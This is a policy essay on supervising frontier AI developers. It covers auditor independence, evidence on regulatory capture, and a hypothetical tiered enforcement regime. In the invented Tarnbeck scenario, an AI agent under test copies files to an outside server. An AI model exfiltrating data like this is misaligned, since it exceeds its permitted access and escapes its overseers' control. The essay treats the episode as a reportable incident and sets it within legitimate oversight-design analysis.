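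His model is international accounting standards. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee to write them, but the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

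The accounting example is good evidence that a private body can write rules that governments trust. It is weaker evidence that auditors will apply those rules honestly, since companies still generally pay their own auditors.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. The state required many industrial plants to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an earlier experiment with the regulator whose inspections they also studied. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the usual system, while the other had new rules for two years:

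- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

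The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, probably because honest reports made owners more worried that the regulator would act. The researchers assigned plants at random, so the new rules are the most likely cause of both changes. But they introduced the rules together, so the experiment cannot show which rule mattered most.

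None of the AI proposals clearly meets all the conditions:

- **Random assignment.** Ball lets developers choose among certifiers, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. A single body like FINRA removes the developer's choice, but it would still have to stop developers from influencing which of its staff examined them.
- **A central pool.** Thomas's levy comes closest, because developers would not pay their examiners directly. Hassabis's plan could also pool the industry's money, but its members might threaten to withdraw it while participation was voluntary.
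- **Repeat checks.** Thomas would let the supervisor examine and punish the industry body. The Cato Institute suggests cross-audits to reveal evaluators that are too lenient. Neither commits to repeating a random share of the tests.

Copying the experiment would be harder in AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, who are scarce, and moving them between companies would expose each company's secrets to more people. A regulator could start with repeatable tests, such as whether a second team can also get past a model's safeguards, and pay the second team directly.

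The table compares the main arrangements. The conventional audit is what Illinois would have if developers hired their own auditors.

| | Who pays | Who picks the examiner | Who can impose a sanction | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public agency** | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The agency | The agency, subject to the courts | The agency, and the public if it publishes them |
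| **FINRA** | Member firms | FINRA | FINRA, with appeal to the SEC, or the SEC itself | FINRA and the SEC; the public sees disciplinary records |
| **Hassabis's standards body** | Mostly the industry | The body | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market | Left open |
| **Nguyen and colleagues' design** | Non-industry funders for standards; companies for shared tools | Public-interest institutions run the evaluations | Left open | The public sees ratings, the developer sees confidential findings, and officials see classified details |
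| **Ball's certifiers** | Probably developers | The developer, from an authorised list | The certifier, by refusing the certificate that brings legal protection | The certifier and the developer; public access left open |
| **Conventional audit** | The developer | The developer | A regulator, if the law gives it the power | The developer, and anyone the law names |
| **Gujarat experiment** | A central pool | Chance | The pollution regulator | The regulator and the plant |

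## Regulatory capture: the evidence and the remedies

Supervisors of AI developers may come to serve the developers instead of the public, which is known as regulatory capture. A captured regulator can be too lenient, but it can also be strict in ways that suit the largest firms. Carpenter and Moss, in their *Introduction* to a collection on preventing capture, describe critics' fear that companies can use a regulator against their rivals. A large AI developer might gain as much from an expensive licensing rule that kept out smaller competitors as from an inspector who overlooked its mistakes.

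### How capture happens

The most obvious cause of regulatory capture is money. An official who hopes for a well-paid job at a bank has a reason not to offend it, and an agency that depends on industry fees may worry about its budget. The movement of staff between regulators and industry is called the revolving door.

Regulators also depend on firms for information. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, points out that financial firms know more than their regulators, so the two must deal with each other constantly. The institute found it hard to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. A supervisor who learns about a new product only from the people selling it may accept their view of its risks, even with no wish to please them.

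In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler influence he calls cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. According to ProMarket, Kwak thinks regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Such officials may sincerely believe they are protecting the public.

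This makes cultural capture hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions have many causes and that nobody has data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, also admits that cultural capture is difficult to distinguish from ordinary ideology. An official who favoured light regulation before taking the job has not been captured just because the industry likes the results.

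Supervision is especially vulnerable to capture because it relies on discretion and confidentiality. If the law sets a fixed fine for a late report, outsiders can check whether the agency imposed it. They cannot easily check a supervisor's decision to accept a firm's explanation, because they see neither the evidence nor the decision. Supervisors keep both secret partly so that firms will speak openly, but this secrecy could also hide unreasonably harsh treatment. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that supervisors sometimes have real power with little accountability.

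### State and federal examiners at the same banks

To measure leniency, researchers need to know how a different regulator would have treated the same firm. American banking offers a rare chance to find out, because state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks. They switch every 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on the bank's size, so a troubled bank cannot choose the gentler examiner for its next visit.

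Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used these rotations from 1996 to 2010 to compare the ratings each kind of examiner gave. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation. If both kinds of examiner were equally strict, each would make about half the rating changes.

| Banks that alternate between | Share of downgrades from federal examiners | Share of upgrades from federal examiners |
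|---|---|---|
| **A state and the Federal Reserve** | 73% | 35% |
| **A state and the FDIC** | 60% | 46% |
| **All banks in the study** | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners made 69 per cent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal examiners, but they did not lend less. Some began to adjust their accounts as a federal examination approached.

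States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and those failures cost more to resolve. Weak local economies could partly explain both the leniency and the failures, since state examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high. But a bank was also more likely to fail later if state examiners had rated it more generously than federal examiners had.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that state examiners were softer because they cared about the local economy and had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that examiners were hoping for jobs at banks. The first version of the study, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), had attributed some of the leniency to capture by the industry. Leniency alone doesn't prove capture, because an examiner who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs may be acting, perhaps mistakenly, on behalf of local people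 rather than the bank.

CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected strongly to that first version. It argued that state and federal examiners coordinate closely, so a rating does not reflect one agency's judgment alone, and that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. Coordination should make the two agencies' ratings more alike, so it cannot easily explain the gap. The point about accuracy is stronger, although the later failures suggest that the harsher ratings were often right.

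CSBS also pointed out that the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in the financial crisis had never faced a formal enforcement action. The rotation covers only smaller banks, so the study cannot show that federal examiners are equally strict with the largest ones, which frontier developers more closely resemble.

### Does the revolving door make regulators lenient?

If officials go easy on banks to win jobs there, fewer of them should move to banks when their agency is being strict. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested this with the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They counted each agency's most severe enforcement orders by state and year, then looked at when staff joined and left.

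More staff left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what the job-hunting theory predicts. Even more people joined the regulators at those times. Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" theory, in which officials gain valuable knowledge of the rules and banks pay for it. Under that theory, officials might favour needlessly complicated rules because these would make their expertise worth more.

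Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve". They compared whole agencies, so a few officials could have traded favours for jobs without changing the overall pattern. Banks may also simply need more former regulators when they are in trouble with current ones.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. When the firms announced the hires, their share prices rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, adjusted for movements in the industry. Investors may have expected either favours or better management.

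The firms then became safer. In the next quarter, their firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average, and they relied less on borrowing. Nothing similar happened when a firm hired a former regulator from an agency that did not oversee it. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before or after a hire. But they could see only public actions, and a supervisor who wanted to help a bank would more likely drop a confidential finding than cancel a public fine.

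Other research does point towards leniency. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Cohen of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. It found that commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more favourably towards it in their final year in office. Job prospects may affect senior officials who cast recorded votes differently from ordinary bank examiners.

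### Drug-review fees and deadlines

Since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines, such as deciding 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months. Reviews became much faster. Critics feared that an agency paid by drug companies would approve unsafe drugs.

Simple comparisons show little change in the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. GAO reported in 2002 that 3.10 per cent of those approved between 1985 and 1992 had left the market for this reason, compared with 3.47 per cent of those approved between 1993 and 2000. The later drugs had been on sale for less time, so more of them could still be withdrawn after the report.

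Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of the book on capture, studied the effects of the deadlines more directly with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In a 2008 New England Journal of Medicine article, they found that FDA decisions bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the most serious kind of warning label. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

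FDA staff replied that the study had some approval dates wrong and that the agency's own data did not support the study's conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. If they are right, rushed decisions do harm, but this is not evidence that the fees made officials loyal to drug companies, because an agency funded by taxpayers could also rush to meet a deadline.

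Faster approval also helps patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by bringing drugs to market sooner, and that drugs later withdrawn had taken at most about 56,000. Patients as well as companies wanted faster reviews, so the industry's support for the Act does not make it a case of capture.

The executive order that lets the US government review an AI model for up to 30 days creates a similar risk of rushed decisions. A regulator could look for rushed decisions by checking whether models cleared in the last few days of the review period caused more trouble later. But with so few frontier models, it might take years to find a pattern.

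### What insiders said about the New York Fed

After the 2008 crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong at the New York Fed. Beim's 2009 review found that some staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up (described in Common Dreams, 2014).

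The review described a culture of groupthink in which managers sought consensus and weakened findings through layers of vetting, while examiners were afraid to make mistakes or contradict their superiors. CU Times (2014) quotes one supervisor who claimed to have seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job". The review partly blamed the deference on inexperience and lack of confidence among the officials who dealt with each bank.

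These accounts are valuable because they come from people who saw confidential decisions being made. But the interviews took place after a disaster, when staff had reasons to blame the institution or one another, and Beim had no similar agency that had avoided the same problems to use as a comparison. A supervisor who is afraid of being wrong may also behave exactly like one who wants to please a bank.

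The right remedy depends on what causes capture. *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, criticises the review for treating capture as a management problem and argues that giving regulators more power over finance will make it worse. Better management would help with timid staff and excessive vetting, but would do less about officials' hopes of a job in the industry.

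### Remedies and their limits

**Rotation.** Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years. If capture can begin within three weeks, this would be far too slow to prevent it, but it could still limit how long a captured official supervises the same company. Silicon Valley Bank's change of supervisory team in 2021 showed the value of new supervisors and the harm an abrupt handover can do. An AI regulator could move a few people at a time, so that each team always has both newcomers and experienced members.

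**Cooling-off periods.** American law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. Wills suggests several years for AI. The revolving-door studies give little reason to think that longer bans would make regulators stricter, and bans might drive away good recruits. Amit Seru, one of the researchers who studied regulators' CVs, told PBS that locking the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that already struggle to keep talented people.

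Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of people who joined bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. Those with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. At the more recent rate, an AI regulator that hired 20 people would have about 13 of them left after three years.

This would be harder in AI. An engineer who could earn $1 million at a developer but had to spend another year in a $200,000 job would lose $800,000. A regulator could limit the ban to companies the official had personally supervised, but with only about six frontier developers, even that might rule out much of the job market. It could also pay people during the ban, which would be better than failing to recruit them.

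**The same review across several firms.** Horizontal reviews can also make an unusually generous team stand out. Suppose six teams each test how their developer protects model weights, and five find serious weaknesses. The sixth developer may have better protection, or its team may be too trusting. A second team could repeat the test to find out. Comparing teams would not reveal an outlook they all shared, as the groupthink at the New York Fed shows. There would also be too few developers for the statistical methods Agarwal and colleagues used.

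**Overlapping agencies.** If two agencies oversaw an AI company, it would have to influence both. The bank study supports this remedy only if both agencies can act at the same time. State and federal regulators oversaw banks simultaneously until the 1990s, when they began alternating examinations. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision then became significantly more lenient because the stricter agency lost some of its control. An AI law could let either agency demand a fix without the other's agreement, but the two might make conflicting demands or each assume that the other was dealing with a problem.

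**Outside review.** Inspectors general and GAO can see confidential files and do not need a good relationship with the regulated firms. They uncovered many of the known failures in food, nursing-home and bank oversight. But they usually investigate late and can only recommend changes, which agencies may reject. Regular reviews of a random sample of decisions, including decisions not to act, would catch problems earlier than an inquiry after a disaster.

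### Giving outsiders a right to act

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a more radical remedy called tripartism. A public interest group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A firm that had captured the regulator would then have to capture the group too.

Scholz's pollution example shows how this could change a firm's choice. Complying costs the firm $2 million, while evading costs $1 million under a lenient agency and $3 million under a strict one. If the agency is captured and always lenient, the firm evades. Now suppose that a group has a chance q of discovering the evasion and forcing strict enforcement. The firm's expected cost of evading, in millions of dollars, becomes

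(1 − q) × 1 + q × 3 = 1 + 2q

When q is above one half, this is more than the $2 million cost of complying, so the group does not need to win every time.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that an overzealous group could punish cooperative firms and destroy their reason to cooperate. They wanted groups to be able to compete for the role, so that one that abused it or became too friendly with the industry could be replaced. Parts of the idea already exist. Several American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, and David Weil's research in the early 1990s found that unionised workplaces received more safety inspections and higher penalties. Unions may be unusually effective because their members face the danger themselves and are on site every day.

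Full access to a supervisor's files would be reckless in AI, because the files could contain trade secrets, details of how to make weapons, and information that would help someone steal a model. A more cautious version would give the full files to a few people with security clearance, who could demand a formal decision from the regulator and challenge that decision in court. The EU's Scientific Panel has less power, since it can alert the Commission but cannot sue anyone. Its members also do not represent the public.

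### Industry influence on AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 paper on regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasised some goals over others. The table lists the methods of influence they mentioned most often.

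| Method | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| **Setting the agenda** | 15 |
| **Advocacy, such as lobbying** | 13 |
| **Influencing academic research** | 10 |
| **Managing what information policymakers receive** | 9 |
| **Cultural capture through status** | 7 |
| **Influencing the media** | 7 |

These interviews help identify where capture might happen, but they can't be used to measure how much has happened, because the sample is small and experts may notice lobbying more easily than quiet friendships. The answers suggest that cooling-off periods would leave much of the problem unaddressed, since a company can influence which dangers officials worry about without offering anyone a job. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding it independently of the industry, and giving civil society more access to policymaking.

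Critics saw a possible example of regulatory capture in the White House framework for reviewing frontier models before release. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the administration finished the framework by 1 August 2026 and showed it to selected technology companies, but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish it. The organisations argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest companies.

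Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

The meetings alone do not prove capture. Officials had good reason to consult the companies whose models they would review, and the framework reportedly exempts open models, which would spare many of the developers who were left out. Still, a small company that might soon build a covered model cannot prepare for rules it has not seen, while its largest rivals can. Outsiders also cannot check whether the companies persuaded officials to weaken the tests. Publishing everything except the dangerous details of the tests would address both complaints.

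### Political control of the US testing centre

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, raises a different concern. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department.

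In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US centre for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration had fired one director within days of hiring them in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

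Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's and would cover just ten engineers paid $1 million each. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

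Political control and industry capture are easy to confuse because both can lead an agency to ignore its own experts. A captured agency serves the industry, while one under political control serves the president, whose aims may help or hurt the industry. The Trump administration used export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models in June, but in September it asked AI companies to police themselves, which most of them probably preferred to regulation. A company could also use political control to its own advantage by lobbying the White House to overrule the testers.

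Political control is not always harmful. Elected officials answer to voters, and they may be the only people able to correct an agency that has grown too close to the industry. The danger is greater when officials can change a technical finding in secret, because voters cannot judge a decision they don't know about.

The remedies differ too. A cooling-off period does nothing about an order from the White House, and protecting the centre's director from dismissal would not make its testers less dependent on developers for information. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may not be able to offer much of that protection anyway.

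Congress could instead require the centre to publish its main findings by a fixed date, leaving out details that would help attackers, and to record any change that officials outside the centre requested. This would expose interference from either source. But some developers might then stop volunteering their models, so Congress would probably have to make access compulsory as well.

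## One AI developer followed through a tiered regime

The fullest current proposal for federal oversight of American developers is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover a company that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that spent $2 billion but kept every model just below 10²⁶ operations would therefore not be covered. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the compute threshold regularly, then adopt a definition based on capabilities.

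The blueprint has three parts:

- **Standards.** Each developer publishes a safety framework that covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The government sets minimum standards for the frameworks and can't later accept a lower level of safety.
- **Assurance.** Officials test models, while standing teams like those at the largest banks examine whether each developer follows its framework. Officials also judge whether the framework is good enough.
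- **Transparency.** Every quarter, developers report confidentially how much of their AI research is automated and how much of that work people check. They report any major change within four business days.

Private verifiers could eventually take over much of the checking. At first the government would do all of it. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each danger. Finally, the government would assign a second verifier to replace its own examiners, though officials would always do some examinations. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator. This arrangement is closer to the successful Gujarat experiment than letting each developer choose and pay its only auditor.

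Only the government could impose binding consequences. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or recall the model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The blueprint doesn't specify which agency would be in charge, how many staff it would need or how large the penalties would be. It also doesn't arrange the penalties in order of severity, so officials could lack mid-level penalties, as food inspectors do.

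### A year at Unicorn AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines how the blueprint would affect a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Unicorn files its framework within 60 days of coming under the law, and a team of 10 to 12 examiners begins working on site. Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. A separate government team then has 30 days to test a version of the model without its safeguards, and Unicorn may start using the model if the team finds no problems.

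The testers get further with cyberattacks than Unicorn's own staff did, far enough to cross a threshold in the company's framework. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to reply with a plan. Internal use stops while the company adds safeguards and repeats its tests. The dispute takes a few weeks and never becomes public. The regulator later requires every developer to do better cyber testing.

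Unicorn cooperates throughout, so the scenario doesn't show what would happen to a company that ignored the letter. The halt also depends on a threshold Unicorn set for itself. A developer with a vaguer framework could argue that it had no duty to stop, unless the government's minimum standards were precise.

### A regime with three tiers

The regime below is a hypothetical example. It borrows from the blueprint and adds intermediate sanctions and rules for escalation. The figures are invented, and a legislature would have to justify its own.

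The enforcement pyramid has six rungs:

1. Private advice.
2. A supervisory finding with a deadline.
3. A fixed penalty of a tenth of a day's revenue for each day that a report is late.
4. A public order, with a penalty of a quarter of a day's revenue for each day until the company fixes the problem.
5. A ban on taking new customers or releasing more capable models, or an outside manager for security or testing.
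6. Suspension or withdrawal of a model, or of the company's permission to train new ones.

Unlike European fines, these penalties use revenue from the latest quarter.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry test** | Spends at least $100 million a year on training | Spends at least $1 billion a year on AI research and development, or has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations | Has a model, released or not, that crosses a capability threshold in the regulator's standard tests |
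| **Reports** | Safety framework every year; incidents within 72 hours | Also quarterly figures on testing, security and automated research | Also monthly figures, and internal records on request |
| **Inspection** | A random fifth of companies each year | Two deep reviews a year | A standing team of 15 to 20, with deep reviews at any time |
| **Release conditions** | Run the standard tests and report the results | Also give 30 days' notice before first use, internal or external | Obtain approval before first use; the regulator has 30 days to decide, or 45 if it gives written reasons |
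| **Available rungs** | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 6 |
| **Triggers** | Late report: rung 3. Finding open after 90 days: next rung | Late report: rung 3. Finding open after 60 days: next rung | Late report: rung 3. Finding open after 30 days: next rung. Same security weakness twice in a year: rung 4 |

A company in any tier moves to Tier 3 as soon as one of its models crosses a capability threshold, so the top tier is available when the danger justifies it. An official can delay an automatic escalation once, for up to 14 days, by signing a written reason.

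Good conduct does not move a company to a lower tier, but a clean year does bring lighter routine reporting.

### Twelve months at Tarnbeck

Tarnbeck is an invented developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and development. Its revenue is $1 billion a quarter, or about $11 million a day. It starts the year in Tier 2.

In February, a model still in training crosses a capability threshold when a standard test shows that it gives novices significant help with planning a biological weapon. Tarnbeck reports the result within four business days and moves to Tier 3 automatically. It pays no penalty because it has broken no rule.

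The supervisors have discretion over safeguards, and they let a small group of researchers keep working on the model in an isolated system. Nobody else may use it yet. Tarnbeck spends five weeks strengthening the safeguards, and the supervisors take another four to test them and approve internal use. Two of the officials who reviewed Tarnbeck in Tier 2 join the new team, to avoid an abrupt handover like the one at Silicon Valley Bank.

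Tarnbeck could have asked a different team to repeat the original test and then gone to court, but it would have stayed in Tier 3 in the meantime. It can return to Tier 2 if it deletes every model above the threshold, or if the regulator raises the threshold, for example because better defences have made the ability less dangerous.

In May, an AI agent under test copies files to an outside server. Tarnbeck's engineers notice the same day, but the company takes nine days to report it instead of the required three. The penalty for six late days is 6 × 0.1 × $11 million, or $6.6 million, and the regulator issues it ten days later. The incident itself leads to an immediate inspection but no fine.

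Supervisors still have to judge why the report was late. They read internal messages and find that Tarnbeck's lawyers spent a week arguing about whether the event counted as an incident. If managers had hidden it deliberately, the supervisors could have started at rung 4. That option matters because a company about to raise billions from investors might willingly pay $6.6 million to keep bad news quiet for six days.

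Tarnbeck has 21 days to appeal to an independent tribunal, for instance to dispute when its staff first knew. After a year without another late report, the regulator stops counting this one against Tarnbeck.

**A repeated security weakness, June to October.** Hackers working for the regulator use a contractor's account to reach a Tarnbeck server that holds model weights. The regulator issues a finding with a 30-day deadline, and Tarnbeck fixes the server and passes a repeat test in July. In September the hackers get into another of Tarnbeck's data centres in the same way.

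The second failure moves Tarnbeck straight to rung 4. The public order names the company but leaves out details that would help a thief. Tarnbeck takes 20 days to fix every site and pays $2.75 million a day, for a total of $55 million. It had put off a $30 million upgrade that would have prevented the problem.

Tarnbeck argues that this is a new weakness because the two data centres run different software. The supervisors conclude that the cause in both cases was poor control of contractors' accounts. The company can challenge this in court. The order stays in force during the case, but the regulator holds the penalty in a separate account and returns it if Tarnbeck wins.

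Daily penalties stop when Tarnbeck fixes the problem. The order ends only after the company passes two surprise tests, three months apart, at sites the regulator chooses. This makes it harder for Tarnbeck to improve only for inspections, as nursing homes often do.

In November, Tarnbeck asks to release a new model to the public. Under the rules, only vetted customers may use a model that can break into at least five of ten simulated computer networks. The test result is disputed because the model breaks into three networks in Tarnbeck's tests and six in the regulator's.

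One possible explanation is that the regulator spent more on computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that cheap tests can understate cyber risks and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The higher result therefore stands for now, and another team has 15 days to repeat the test.

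The second team discovers that the first team accidentally left passwords in two of the networks. After it removes them, the model breaks into only four networks. The supervisors approve the release on day 44, two weeks after the normal deadline. If the model would have earned $2 million a day, the false alarm cost Tarnbeck $28 million.

Supervisors decide how much computing to use, but must set the amount before testing starts so that neither side can change it to get a preferred result. They can also require extra monitoring, since four is close to the limit. If the second test had confirmed the first, Tarnbeck could have asked three independent experts with security clearance to review the method within ten days, and then gone to court. The restriction to vetted customers would end if the experts overturned the result or Tarnbeck showed that its safeguards stopped the attacks.

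Tarnbeck's penalties for the year total $61.6 million, about 1.5 per cent of its revenue. This is a much larger share than most fined nursing homes pay.

### How many people the top tier needs

Tier 3 needs 75 to 100 supervisors, with 15 to 20 for each of five developers. IFP, a think tank, estimates that each technical employee at the US government's AI testing centre costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. At those rates, Tier 3 would need 83 to 117 people, including support workers, and cost $29 million to $41 million a year.

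That doesn't include separate testing teams like the one that examined Unicorn's model. IFP estimates that a testing centre able to carry out all its current tasks would cost $84 million a year, which would bring the total to as much as $125 million. Unicorn is the twelfth company to come under its fictional law, so teams of 10 to 12 at each of the twelve companies would require 120 to 144 examiners.

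The EU is the closest to having enough staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two AI Office units responsible for regulation and for the risks of advanced models had 71 people in total in summer 2026, and expected about 40 more posts in 2027. But these units have much more to do than supervise five companies. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, in a parliamentary reply earlier that year, said the whole office had more than 140 staff, with just over 40 in its AI safety unit. If the safety unit were divided evenly among five developers, each would get about eight people.

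Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Britain's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, and the government announced another £120 million for it in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute cannot regulate developers and doesn't receive information on how they train their leading models. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. This suggests some experts will accept much lower pay for public work, though perhaps not for many years.

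The American centre has neither. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had more than three times the American centre's staff, and that neither officials nor developers had any legal duty to listen to the American centre. If the British institute had roughly 100 employees, as The New York Times reported, the American centre had no more than about 33. Supervising five developers would take at least twice that many people, even if the centre stopped all its other work. A budget presentation by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, includes a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. That would roughly cover the cheapest version of Tier 3, but no testing.

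### What a legislature should ask each year

The number of inspections or fines would be a poor measure of whether this regime was working, since fines could fall simply because supervisors had become timid. The table lists more useful figures, again with invented limits.

| Yearly figure | Reading that would suggest failure |
|---|---|
| **Findings past their deadline, and how many led to a higher rung** | More than one in ten led neither to escalation nor to a signed reason for waiting |
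| **Fixed weaknesses that return within a year** | More than a quarter, or no improvement over three years |
| **Incidents that developers reported themselves, on time** | Victims, journalists or whistleblowers revealed more incidents than developers did |
| **Test results that a second team overturned** | More than a quarter, or very few second tests |
| **Deep reviews finished before the developer replaced the model** | Fewer than half |
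| **Models above a capability threshold that random checks found in Tiers 1 and 2** | Any |
| **Supervisors in post, and how long they stay** | Any Tier 3 team with fewer than 15 people for six months |

The clearest sign of failure would be a growing number of overdue findings while supervisors rarely used stronger enforcement measures. Findings piled up similarly at Silicon Valley Bank. A legislature that saw this happening with AI developers could ask why before an accident occurred.

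To keep supervisors from overstating their own success, an outside auditor such as GAO should compile the numbers from the regulator's files and check a random sample of closed findings. The top tier has only five companies, so a few cases could change the percentages a lot. Legislators would therefore also need to see the cases themselves, in private when they involve secrets.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the whole regime expire after nine years unless Congress renews it, with the GAO reviewing each part beforehand. Those reviews would come mainly in the later years, so annual figures would let Congress correct a weak regime much sooner.
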